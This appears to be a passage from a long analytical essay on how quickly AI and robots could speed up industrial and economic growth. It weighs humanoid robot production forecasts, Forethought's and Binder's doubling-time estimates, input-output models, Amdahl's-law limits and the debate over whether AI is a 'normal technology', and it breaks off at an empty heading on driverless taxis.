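A robot that could do most factory work could also help make more robots, so robots might multiply much faster than earlier machines did. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, assuming people still run the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that an economy in which machines did all the work could double in about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets the same answer by a more careful method, but in his model electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time. The Forethought and Binder estimates both start from the point when machines can do all the work, which they can't yet.

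### Robot production with people in charge

The ranges for 2030 in this table come from Denain and Rivière, who assume a demand shock at the end of 2027, when robots become able to do most manual jobs.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 | Yearly rate clearly achievable by end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
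| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so the total number of robots is a poor guide to how much factory work robots do. Humanoid output has grown fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the machines for research or publicity. Extending that trend would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this extrapolation, so they also look at how quickly companies could build factories and obtain parts.

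Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With ample money and demand, a robot factory might take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant could take six to ten months.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They scale up from the output per square foot of RoboFab, a plant where the American company Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year, and assume it will reach 60% of that target. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These are small numbers for a large country, but RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year today, so the estimate assumes its output will grow at least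 twelvefold.

Precision gears set a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for force. The fairly simple humanoid in the calculation uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. The supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and there are far more cameras and batteries than robot makers could use.

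Reducer makers already plan to expand, and Denain and Rivière think a fourfold increase by 2030 is a reasonable minimum. They think a demand shock could make it 10- to 30-fold, because the parts don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking. Most of the difference between their cautious and ambitious ranges for humanoids comes from this assumption.

Raising output from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 10 million a year in 2030 would be a 625-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings in 60 months. Output would have to double every 6.5 months and grow about 3.6-fold each year. Among the wartime cases, only American tanks and synthetic rubber grew faster. Because the estimate is for the production rate at the end of 2030, makers would have about six more months, so output could double about every seven months instead. Even then, they would have built only about 8.5 million humanoids in total,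 in a world with more than 400 million manufacturing workers. In AI 2027, factories make a million robots of various kinds every month two years earlier.

The actual numbers could exceed these ranges, which leave out robots that build robots and any superhuman management. Denain and Rivière expect robot labour to speed up production only after the first few waves of capable robots. In their scenario, that would leave little time for it to raise output before the end of 2030.

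### What humanoids were doing in late 2026

Humanoid output in 2026 has almost kept up with the path to 10 million, which requires 58,000 robots that year. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year, about 3.1 times the 2025 figure. First-half shipments alone exceeded Berg Insight's full-year forecast of 16,000. Third-quarter shipments passed 16,000, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank raised its 2026 forecast for China from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000.

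Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone. The two sources may count different machines as humanoids, so growth rates are safer to use when the figures for both years come from the same firm.

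Market researchers expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, with the number doubling about once a year. Today's supply of reducers would allow almost exactly that many humanoids. The forecast is about a third of the lowest output that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a demand shock.

Such a shock would require robots that are much more useful than today's. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19% did service work such as greeting or guiding people. Factories took 13% and warehouses 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. The Chinese company AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about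 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT之家 says factory and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

Tesla has the most ambitious factory plans. It stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and announced in October that it was building its Optimus humanoid there instead, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The conversion took less than six months, slightly faster than the estimate for a car plant. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year but has not published its actual output. It will keep the first robots and have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks to produce training data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

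In September Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, but the hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up and the AI could not handle tasks beyond its training (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Several hundred a week is only a few per cent of what the world's reducer supply would allow, so a company can run short of suitable parts long before the industry reaches its limit. Tesla now plans its first deliveries to customers for late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Some company would have to solve these problems within about a year for a demand shock to come at the end of 2027.

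### Forethought's three stages

Forethought expects an industrial explosion in three stages, beginning after AI can do most cognitive work. AI first directs human workers, perhaps by watching through their phones and telling them what to do next. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. In the last stage, tiny machines assemble products from very small parts, much as living cells do.

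AI direction alone might raise physical output about tenfold. Forethought gets this figure by multiplying three rough estimates:

- Each worker becomes about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better management triples output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs.

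Together these gains make 12, which Forethought rounds down. But the first two gains overlap, since the best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers and own better machines. The last gain requires more equipment as well as more people. A car plant with twice the workers still needs twice the steel to make twice the cars, and the steelworks needs more furnaces and power. A tenfold rise in output would therefore take years of construction, even if workers learned to follow the AI's advice in a week.

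### Two routes to a doubling time of one year

For the stage when robots do all the work, Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories are worth with what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, but only their ratio affects the result.)

doubling time = capital / value added per year = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

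This division leaves out compounding. If manufacturers continuously reinvested everything, the doubling time would be ln 2 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of their capital also wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

The weakest step is treating all of that added value as new factories. American manufacturers also make food, medicines and petrol, which can't become part of a production line. They don't construct their own buildings, mine their ore or generate most of their power, so the calculation leaves out the capital of the industries that do. Correcting this would require data on what each industry buys from the others.

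Forethought then shortens its estimate from about two years to "1 year or less" by assuming that superhuman AI would make the equipment two to four times as productive. This assumption is a guess about management, and the capital figures provide no evidence for it.

The other way to estimate this is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

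Forethought recognises that this estimate is too optimistic. The price of a robot today reflects factory costs spread over about ten years. If the robot population doubled every two years, new factories would have to pay for themselves about five times as fast. A robot would earn 4.8 times its cost in two years (Forethought says six times), which would roughly cover the extra expense. Building factories within months would also cost more than building them at a normal pace. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then halves it, assuming that AI removes the cost of human engineers and managers.

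The $240,000 depends on human wages. A company would pay that much for the first robots because the alternative would be hiring several people, but an hour of robot work would sell for far less in a country with a billion robots. So the calculation shows that buyers would have a strong reason to order robots, but gives little idea of how fast factories could make them. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and suggests a doubling time of around a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

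### Would each doubling be faster than the last?

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An experience curve measures this as the fall in unit cost each time the total number ever made doubles. Forethought lists estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. These are 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware and similar products, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and about 3 for the economy as a whole. For robots it is 1, but that estimate comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. Forethought settles on 1 to 5.

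The argument is that if robots cost half as much to make, the same factories could make them twice as fast. Suppose the cost halved after every three doublings, and the first three doublings took a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months. All the doublings together would never take more than six years, so some physical limit would have to end the process. If the cost halved after every five doublings instead, the total would never exceed ten years.

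Applied to robots, this argument assumes that a cheaper machine is also quicker to make. But a company can cut costs by buying cheaper steel or using a larger furnace, and neither makes the furnace quicker to build. The system also grows only as fast as its slowest essential part. If robots improved quickly but power stations did not, robot makers would soon lack electricity. Forethought admits that this applies to factories and other equipment.

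Forethought also extends the curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. By its estimate, this would power 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times the number made by 2025. Under its middle assumption, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours. Few products have ever grown anywhere near a billionfold, so this extrapolation is closer to a thought experiment than a forecast.

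### What input-output tables add

Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, fixes the weak step in Forethought's capital calculation by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he projected US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government's 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each one uses.

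The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. (QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* gives the textbook version.) Imagine an economy with only two industries, one making machines and the other making electricity. Nothing wears out, and these are their needs for each $1 of yearly output:

| | Machine-making | Electricity |
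|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | $0.25 | None |
| Machines installed | $1 | $4 |

Suppose the economy has $200 million of machines, half in machine factories and half in power stations. The power stations generate $25 million of electricity a year, exactly what the factories need to make $100 million of new machines. If the owners divide the new machines equally between the two industries, both grow at 50% a year. With continuous reinvestment, the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years. No other division would sustain faster growth, because extra machines in the factories would lack power, and extra machines in the power stations would generate electricity that nobody could use.

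For hundreds of industries, the condition is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. The table A gives the goods industries use up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital needed for each unit of output. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

Binder assumes that AI can do all human work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The technical analysis behind his essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, adds the costs and delays one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times in months.

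| Assumption added at each step | Current working hours | Plants staffed around the clock | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computer chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| More output for people to consume | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Doubling in about a year therefore seems plausible for a fully automated economy that reinvests all its output. Even with construction delays, doubling would take less than two years. Binder estimates that it would take 20 months if half of output went to people instead. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but Binder expects reinvestment to rise because a country or company that reinvested less would soon fall behind its rivals.

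He goes too far when he says in his essay that robots and chips costing ten times as much would make no significant difference. In the analysis behind the essay, that change lengthens the doubling time at current working hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years. We don't yet know what a robot that can replace a worker will cost, so cost is a large source of uncertainty.

### Starting from today's economy

The maximum rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output and construction about 20%, compared with 1% and 5% in the United States today. An economy that mostly produces healthcare, housing and restaurant meals would first have to build the factories that make machines.

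The two-industry example shows why this takes time. Suppose it started with $180 million of machines in power stations and only $20 million in machine factories. At their starting rate, the factories could make only $20 million of machines a year. The owners would do best to put every new machine into the factories, which would then double about every eight months. Electricity output would not grow until the factories had caught up with the power stations, after 2.2 years, and would double about 3.6 years from the start.

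*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* does this calculation with the real tables, grouped into 71 sectors, with people's consumption held at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities take 4.3 years to double if plants keep their current working hours, or 2.4 years if they run around the clock. Construction delays of half a year lengthen the faster case to about four years. If consumption also rises, doubling takes roughly four to five years. The next doubling takes about two more years, because by then the economy has the right mix.

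China doubled its electricity output in about five or six years in the early 2000s, with human workers and ordinary machines, so a four-year doubling is not absurd for an economy that devotes itself to growth. But even if machines took over all work now, in December 2026, electricity output at that rate would not double until around the end of 2030.

Robots would multiply faster than power stations. In the same model, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The model's author notes that this early growth is broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's upper estimates, which come from counting parts and factories. Neither method tests whether AI can control the robots.

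Better production methods could shorten these doubling times. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes the economy can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best recipe for each product from any US table since 1947, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth because solar panels and batteries need more capital. Binder expects the doubling time without fossil fuels to be closer to two years at today's production costs.

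### Solar panels, rats and algae

In the long run, growth depends on how quickly an energy system can generate as much energy as it took to build. Today's large solar farms take about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a solar power system designed to be copied quickly, with panels that last one year instead of 25. It uses very thin perovskite cells, which companies have not yet made on a large scale. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

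The design would take longer to double, because workers have to process the materials and build the factories first. With these steps included, it could double in about 16 days, and other versions in 9 to 23 days. This is a limit set by energy, not a forecast for the whole economy. If energy were free but steelworks and machine factories stayed as they are, the economy's doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half. Chips, vehicles and robots have much longer supply chains than solar panels, and the post's author accepts that they might be the slower part.

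The one-year panels would also be a burden once growth slowed, because a country would have to replace all of them every year to keep its electricity supply steady.

Forethought estimates a similar top speed from how fast animal populations grow. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought chose animals with brains because self-copying machines would have to carry out complicated tasks. But rats eat proteins, fats and sugars that other organisms have already made. In that way they resemble a robot factory that receives finished motors, gears and chips, and such a factory could double quickly without much difficulty.

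Algae are a better comparison, since they build themselves from water, carbon dioxide, minerals and sunlight. The fastest double every couple of hours, so no physical law prevents rapid self-copying from raw materials. However, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out, algae can't generate electricity, hold a large stable shape or send energy over long distances. An algal cell also makes only more algae, while an industrial economy has to make mines, furnaces, chip factories and thousands of kinds of machine. Engineers therefore can't use biological doubling times to estimate how long it would take to copy a steelworks.

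### What could slow the doubling?

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. That is more than four doublings, enough to last well beyond 2030. This is a good reply if automation is nearly complete, but if people still had to do a quarter of the work, output could grow only fourfold, and the remaining jobs might require skills or be in places that suit few of the freed workers. The humanoid robots of 2026 are nowhere near doing three-quarters of factory work.

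Design changes delayed production in American aircraft factories during the Second World War, and they could delay robot production even if the robots worked well. Tesla expects to keep refining Optimus's AI, mechanics and service life until the end of 2027, according to Teslarati. A company that builds ten factories before it settles on a design for the robot's hand may have to re-equip all ten. Binder's calculation leaves out this problem because it assumes that technology doesn't change, but the first capable robots would be new products. AI could test many designs in simulation and reduce the number of mistakes, but finding out whether a finger lasts through two years of work would still require a long trial or a reliable accelerated test.

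Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment, but argues that a permissive state or country would attract the factories and force others to follow. That seems plausible over decades. The permissive country would also need access to mines, chip factories and machine-tool makers, most of which are in countries with their own rules. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, but a forecast that ends in 2030 covers only a few years. In the transition model, raising the average construction delay from six months to a year adds about a year and a half to the first doubling of electricity.

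Land is a weaker objection, at least at first. The factories for 10 million humanoids a year would have about ten square kilometres of floor space. The fast-copying solar design could supply 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's current energy use, from less than 2% of the world's land. At that scale it would use up today's known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium. Companies are more likely to run short of sites that have a grid connection, water and neighbours who don't object.

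The last objection is that all the dollar figures come from an economy with human workers. This is a serious problem for Forethought's estimate that a robot earns $240,000 a year, but less so for growth rates calculated from input-output tables, because those depend on physical proportions. If the price of machines halved, the value of the machines a factory owned and the value of those it made would both halve, so the growth rate would stay the same. Denain and Rivière's limits come from counts of parts, so they hardly depend on prices.

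Prices can still be misleading where the tables average very different products. A machine that prints patterns on advanced chips may be in the same broad industry as much simpler equipment, but few companies make it and delivery can take more than a year. In the comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, the same analysis under another title, readers argued that chip production could be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, and that companies could compensate for long waits by building more capacity. But he agreed that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck, and said he had not yet studied chips in detail.

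## Do past rates still apply if AI does the research and planning?

When past technologies spread, people did all the research, planning and management. If AI took over that work, the historical rates would still be a good guide to delays with other causes, such as slow experiments, cautious regulators and habits that take years to change. Writers disagree about how much of the past delay had those other causes. Some put AI in the same reference class as electricity and the internet. Others think AI able to do what skilled people do would be more like a huge new workforce, so no earlier machine is a fair comparison.

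### How a fixed share limits the speed-up

Suppose nothing can shorten a share s of the time a technology takes, while AI makes everything else go m times as fast. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help little if part of a program has to run one step at a time. If 30% of the time is fixed and the rest goes ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7. The average adoption lag of 45 years would fall to about 17 years, or to 13.5 if everything else took no time at all.

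| Share of the time that is fixed | 45-year lag if the rest goes 10 times as fast | 45-year lag if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 years | 22.5 years |
| 30% | 17 years | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 8.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 6.5 years | 2.3 years |

A tenfold speed-up can't cut 45 years to four, because a tenth of 45 is 4.5. Even an unlimited speed-up could do it only if no more than 9% of the time were fixed, meaning that it can't be shortened. Leading countries have a better chance. With a tenfold speed-up, the average US lag of 21 years would fall to about eight years if 30% of it were fixed, and to four if 10% were. The technology would then still have to spread within the country.

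Nobody has measured s for technology in general, and it varies. In the worked example, a new medicine takes 14.5 years, and animal tests, treatment, follow-up and the gaps between trials account for 6 of them, or about 41%. The fixed time can also change. It fell for Covid vaccines because companies built factories while the trials were still running, and it could rise if AI led to many more drug trials competing for the same patients.

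Dario Amodei, who expects AI to speed up biology tenfold, gives his own list of limits on how much intelligence can speed up progress. Cells, animals and machines can only work so fast. Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too chaotic to predict well. Laws, habits and resistance to change also cause delays, and physics sets absolute limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments. By the formula, his tenfold speed-up is possible only if at most a tenth of the time biological research takes is truly fixed.

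### Where Narayanan and Kapoor place the delays

The fullest case for still using past rates is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI may keep improving quickly and compare its importance to that of electricity, but they expect its economic effects to take decades. After a model improves, companies still have to build products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws often have to change. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that self-improving AI would face the same obstacles, because these lie outside the AI.

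The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members think that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to overcome most of these obstacles.

#### Testing and learning from use

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Carmakers used a similar feedback loop, in which better software let cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. The loop took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough to run on real roads.

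They also describe an AI tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was useless for an early warning. Mistakes like this are hard to find without using a product in its real setting.

The AI Futures Project answers that these limits come from how much data today's AI needs. Teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, so learning to drive can't physically require two decades of practice. Future AI may learn at least as much from each hour as a teenager does.

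This is a good reply about learning to drive, but a company also has to prove that its cars are safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The required distance doesn't depend on how quickly the software learned. A larger fleet would cover it sooner, and evidence on minor crashes builds up faster than evidence on deaths, but regulators would have to let the larger fleet onto the roads first.

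Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a related question behind the whole dispute: whether anyone can develop AGI in an "ivory tower", away from real workplaces. If AI has to learn most jobs by doing them, it will become capable only as fast as organisations let it try them.

#### Organisations

Much of the knowledge used in a factory or hospital isn't written down, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI developers to have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the slow parts stay slow because of regulation or a lack of coordination. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

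The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most careful organisations, when the boldest ones determine how fast adoption happens. AI is also unusually easy to adopt, because a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. The group cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Another survey it cites covered only doctors who already used programs like ChatGPT, and found that 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

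Binder expects human-level AI to enter the economy much as skilled labourers would, rather than spreading like cars or trains. The buyer of a new machine has to rearrange the work around it, whereas a new employee can ask questions and adapt to the workplace.

Past waves of skilled immigration give some evidence of how fast an economy could absorb AI workers. The economist Rachel Friedberg has described how immigrants from the Soviet Union and its successor states increased Israel's population by 12% between 1990 and 1994. Many had university degrees. Most of the immigrants found work within a few years, much faster than factories switched to electric motors. But many engineers and doctors at first took jobs well below their training, because they needed licences, Hebrew or an employer with a suitable post. AI workers would speak the language but might still lack the licences. They would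 also need equipment, so adding many AI chemists to a laboratory would achieve little unless the laboratory expanded too.

#### Rules

The two sides also differ over what ought to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably should not let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people or institutions, even if this slows progress. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies with superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. If so, political choices determine part of s, and past rates are a guide to that part only while governments keep making similar choices.

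The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers than other fields, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories. Its argument relies mostly on rapid adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. Its evidence is therefore stronger for software than for new machines, crops and medicines.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving that. Their judgment already looks dated, because by August 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, although people still directed the work.

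A slow start would not settle the dispute over whether past rates still apply. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that industrial growth would start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, and then become much faster. Modest physical change by 2030 is therefore compatible with both sides' views, which differ more about the 2030s.

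### Weak links

Economists make a similar argument about output instead of time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential. Even if machines did some of them without limit, the others would still hold back total output. How much they would hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. At zero, the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, while at one or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.

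If tasks that now account for a share a of costs became free and unlimited, and nothing else changed, output would rise by this factor:

gain = (1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.3, unlimited software would raise US output by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. Cognitive labour is roughly a third, and replacing all of it with unlimited AI would raise output by just under a fifth. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the equation becomes the speed-up formula with unlimited m, where 1 − a is the fixed share.

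These gains look small partly because the calculation assumes that every remaining worker stays in the same job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar model to research, but lets people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. The exponent then becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming that people did all the tasks to begin with, that every task is equally important, and that σ is 0.3.

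| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Gain if people stay in their old tasks | Gain if people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 720-fold |

Binder's claim that output could grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20 belongs in the right-hand column. His figure is lower than 72 because it assumes fixed proportions. Much of the gap between his estimate and the smallest ones from Jones and Tonetti therefore comes from different assumptions about whether displaced workers can take over the remaining work. Many could over decades, but few programmers are likely to become electricians or trial nurses within four years, so the left-hand column is probably the better guide to 2030. Extra people don't help where the weak link is the time an animal takes to respond to a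 drug.

#### How fast growth might rise

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. In this faster scenario, incomes in the model become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

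Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary, and in the fast version the economy starts out growing at 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites a figure of 13% for 2040, perhaps from a later version. The blogger thinks even that is too low and expects at least 30%, because he expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

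Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, he notes, but people still decide which one to invert. This example may not last, since AI companies are trying to automate the choice of what to calculate. Repairing furnaces and recruiting patients are more durable weak links.

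### The Industrial Revolution as a break with the past

Past rates have been a very poor guide before. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, and by about 3% a year in the twentieth century. A forecaster in 1750 who relied on the previous thousand years would have missed this tenfold rise in the growth rate.

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments over whether AI could cause another tenfold rise in economic growth, to about 30% a year, at which output doubles every 2.6 years. The case for it starts with the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can therefore roughly double its output with existing ideas, and its extra researchers add new ones. For most of history, more output also meant more people, so growth could lead to faster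 growth. This stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it, because an economy can use extra output to make more chips, which can run more AI workers and researchers.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could do most human work, but that high confidence was not justified. They were unsure about the strength of regulation, physical bottlenecks, the value of superhuman abilities and the pace of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about most of these questions too.

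The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that the rate of economic growth can change, but weaker evidence that it can change quickly. In Britain, where it began, income per head probably grew by less than 1% a year until the 1830s, half a century after James Watt's improved steam engine went on sale. Growth took much longer to speed up in the world as a whole.

More recent technologies, by contrast, have not changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises Jones's observation that US income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. These inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%.

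A forecaster can compare AI with many important technologies, none of which clearly raised long-run growth, or with one or two economic revolutions that did. AI that only helps people work belongs with the larger group. AI that could replace nearly all human work would have no real precedent among the inventions since 1870, so the larger group would be little help in predicting its eventual effects.

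### AI's own spread among people and firms

AI has reached individuals very quickly. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, Bick, Blandin and Deming put use at about 55% of adults and 5% to 6% of working hours.

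Counting users can mislead because, as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users ran them on any given day. These models did better on hard problems, but users had to select them. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in 2025, use rose dramatically, so in this case a small design change removed most of the delay.

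Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then asked a broader question about any business use, and that share rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to mid-2026. If adoption follows a logistic curve that ends with every firm using AI, the first rise implies a spread time of about 8 years and the second about 12. Both are much shorter than the roughly 30 years for electric motors in factories. However, a firm may count as a user when one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so firms that depend on AI are probably much rarer.

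AI should face the fewest obstacles in software, but even there, product releases have risen much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up formula implies that about 64% of the work behind a release had not sped up at all. Instant coding would then raise releases by at most 56%. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of the range and more activity doesn't always mean faster work. Programmers may also learn to automate testing, review and design, which would shrink the 64%.

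### Driverless taxis

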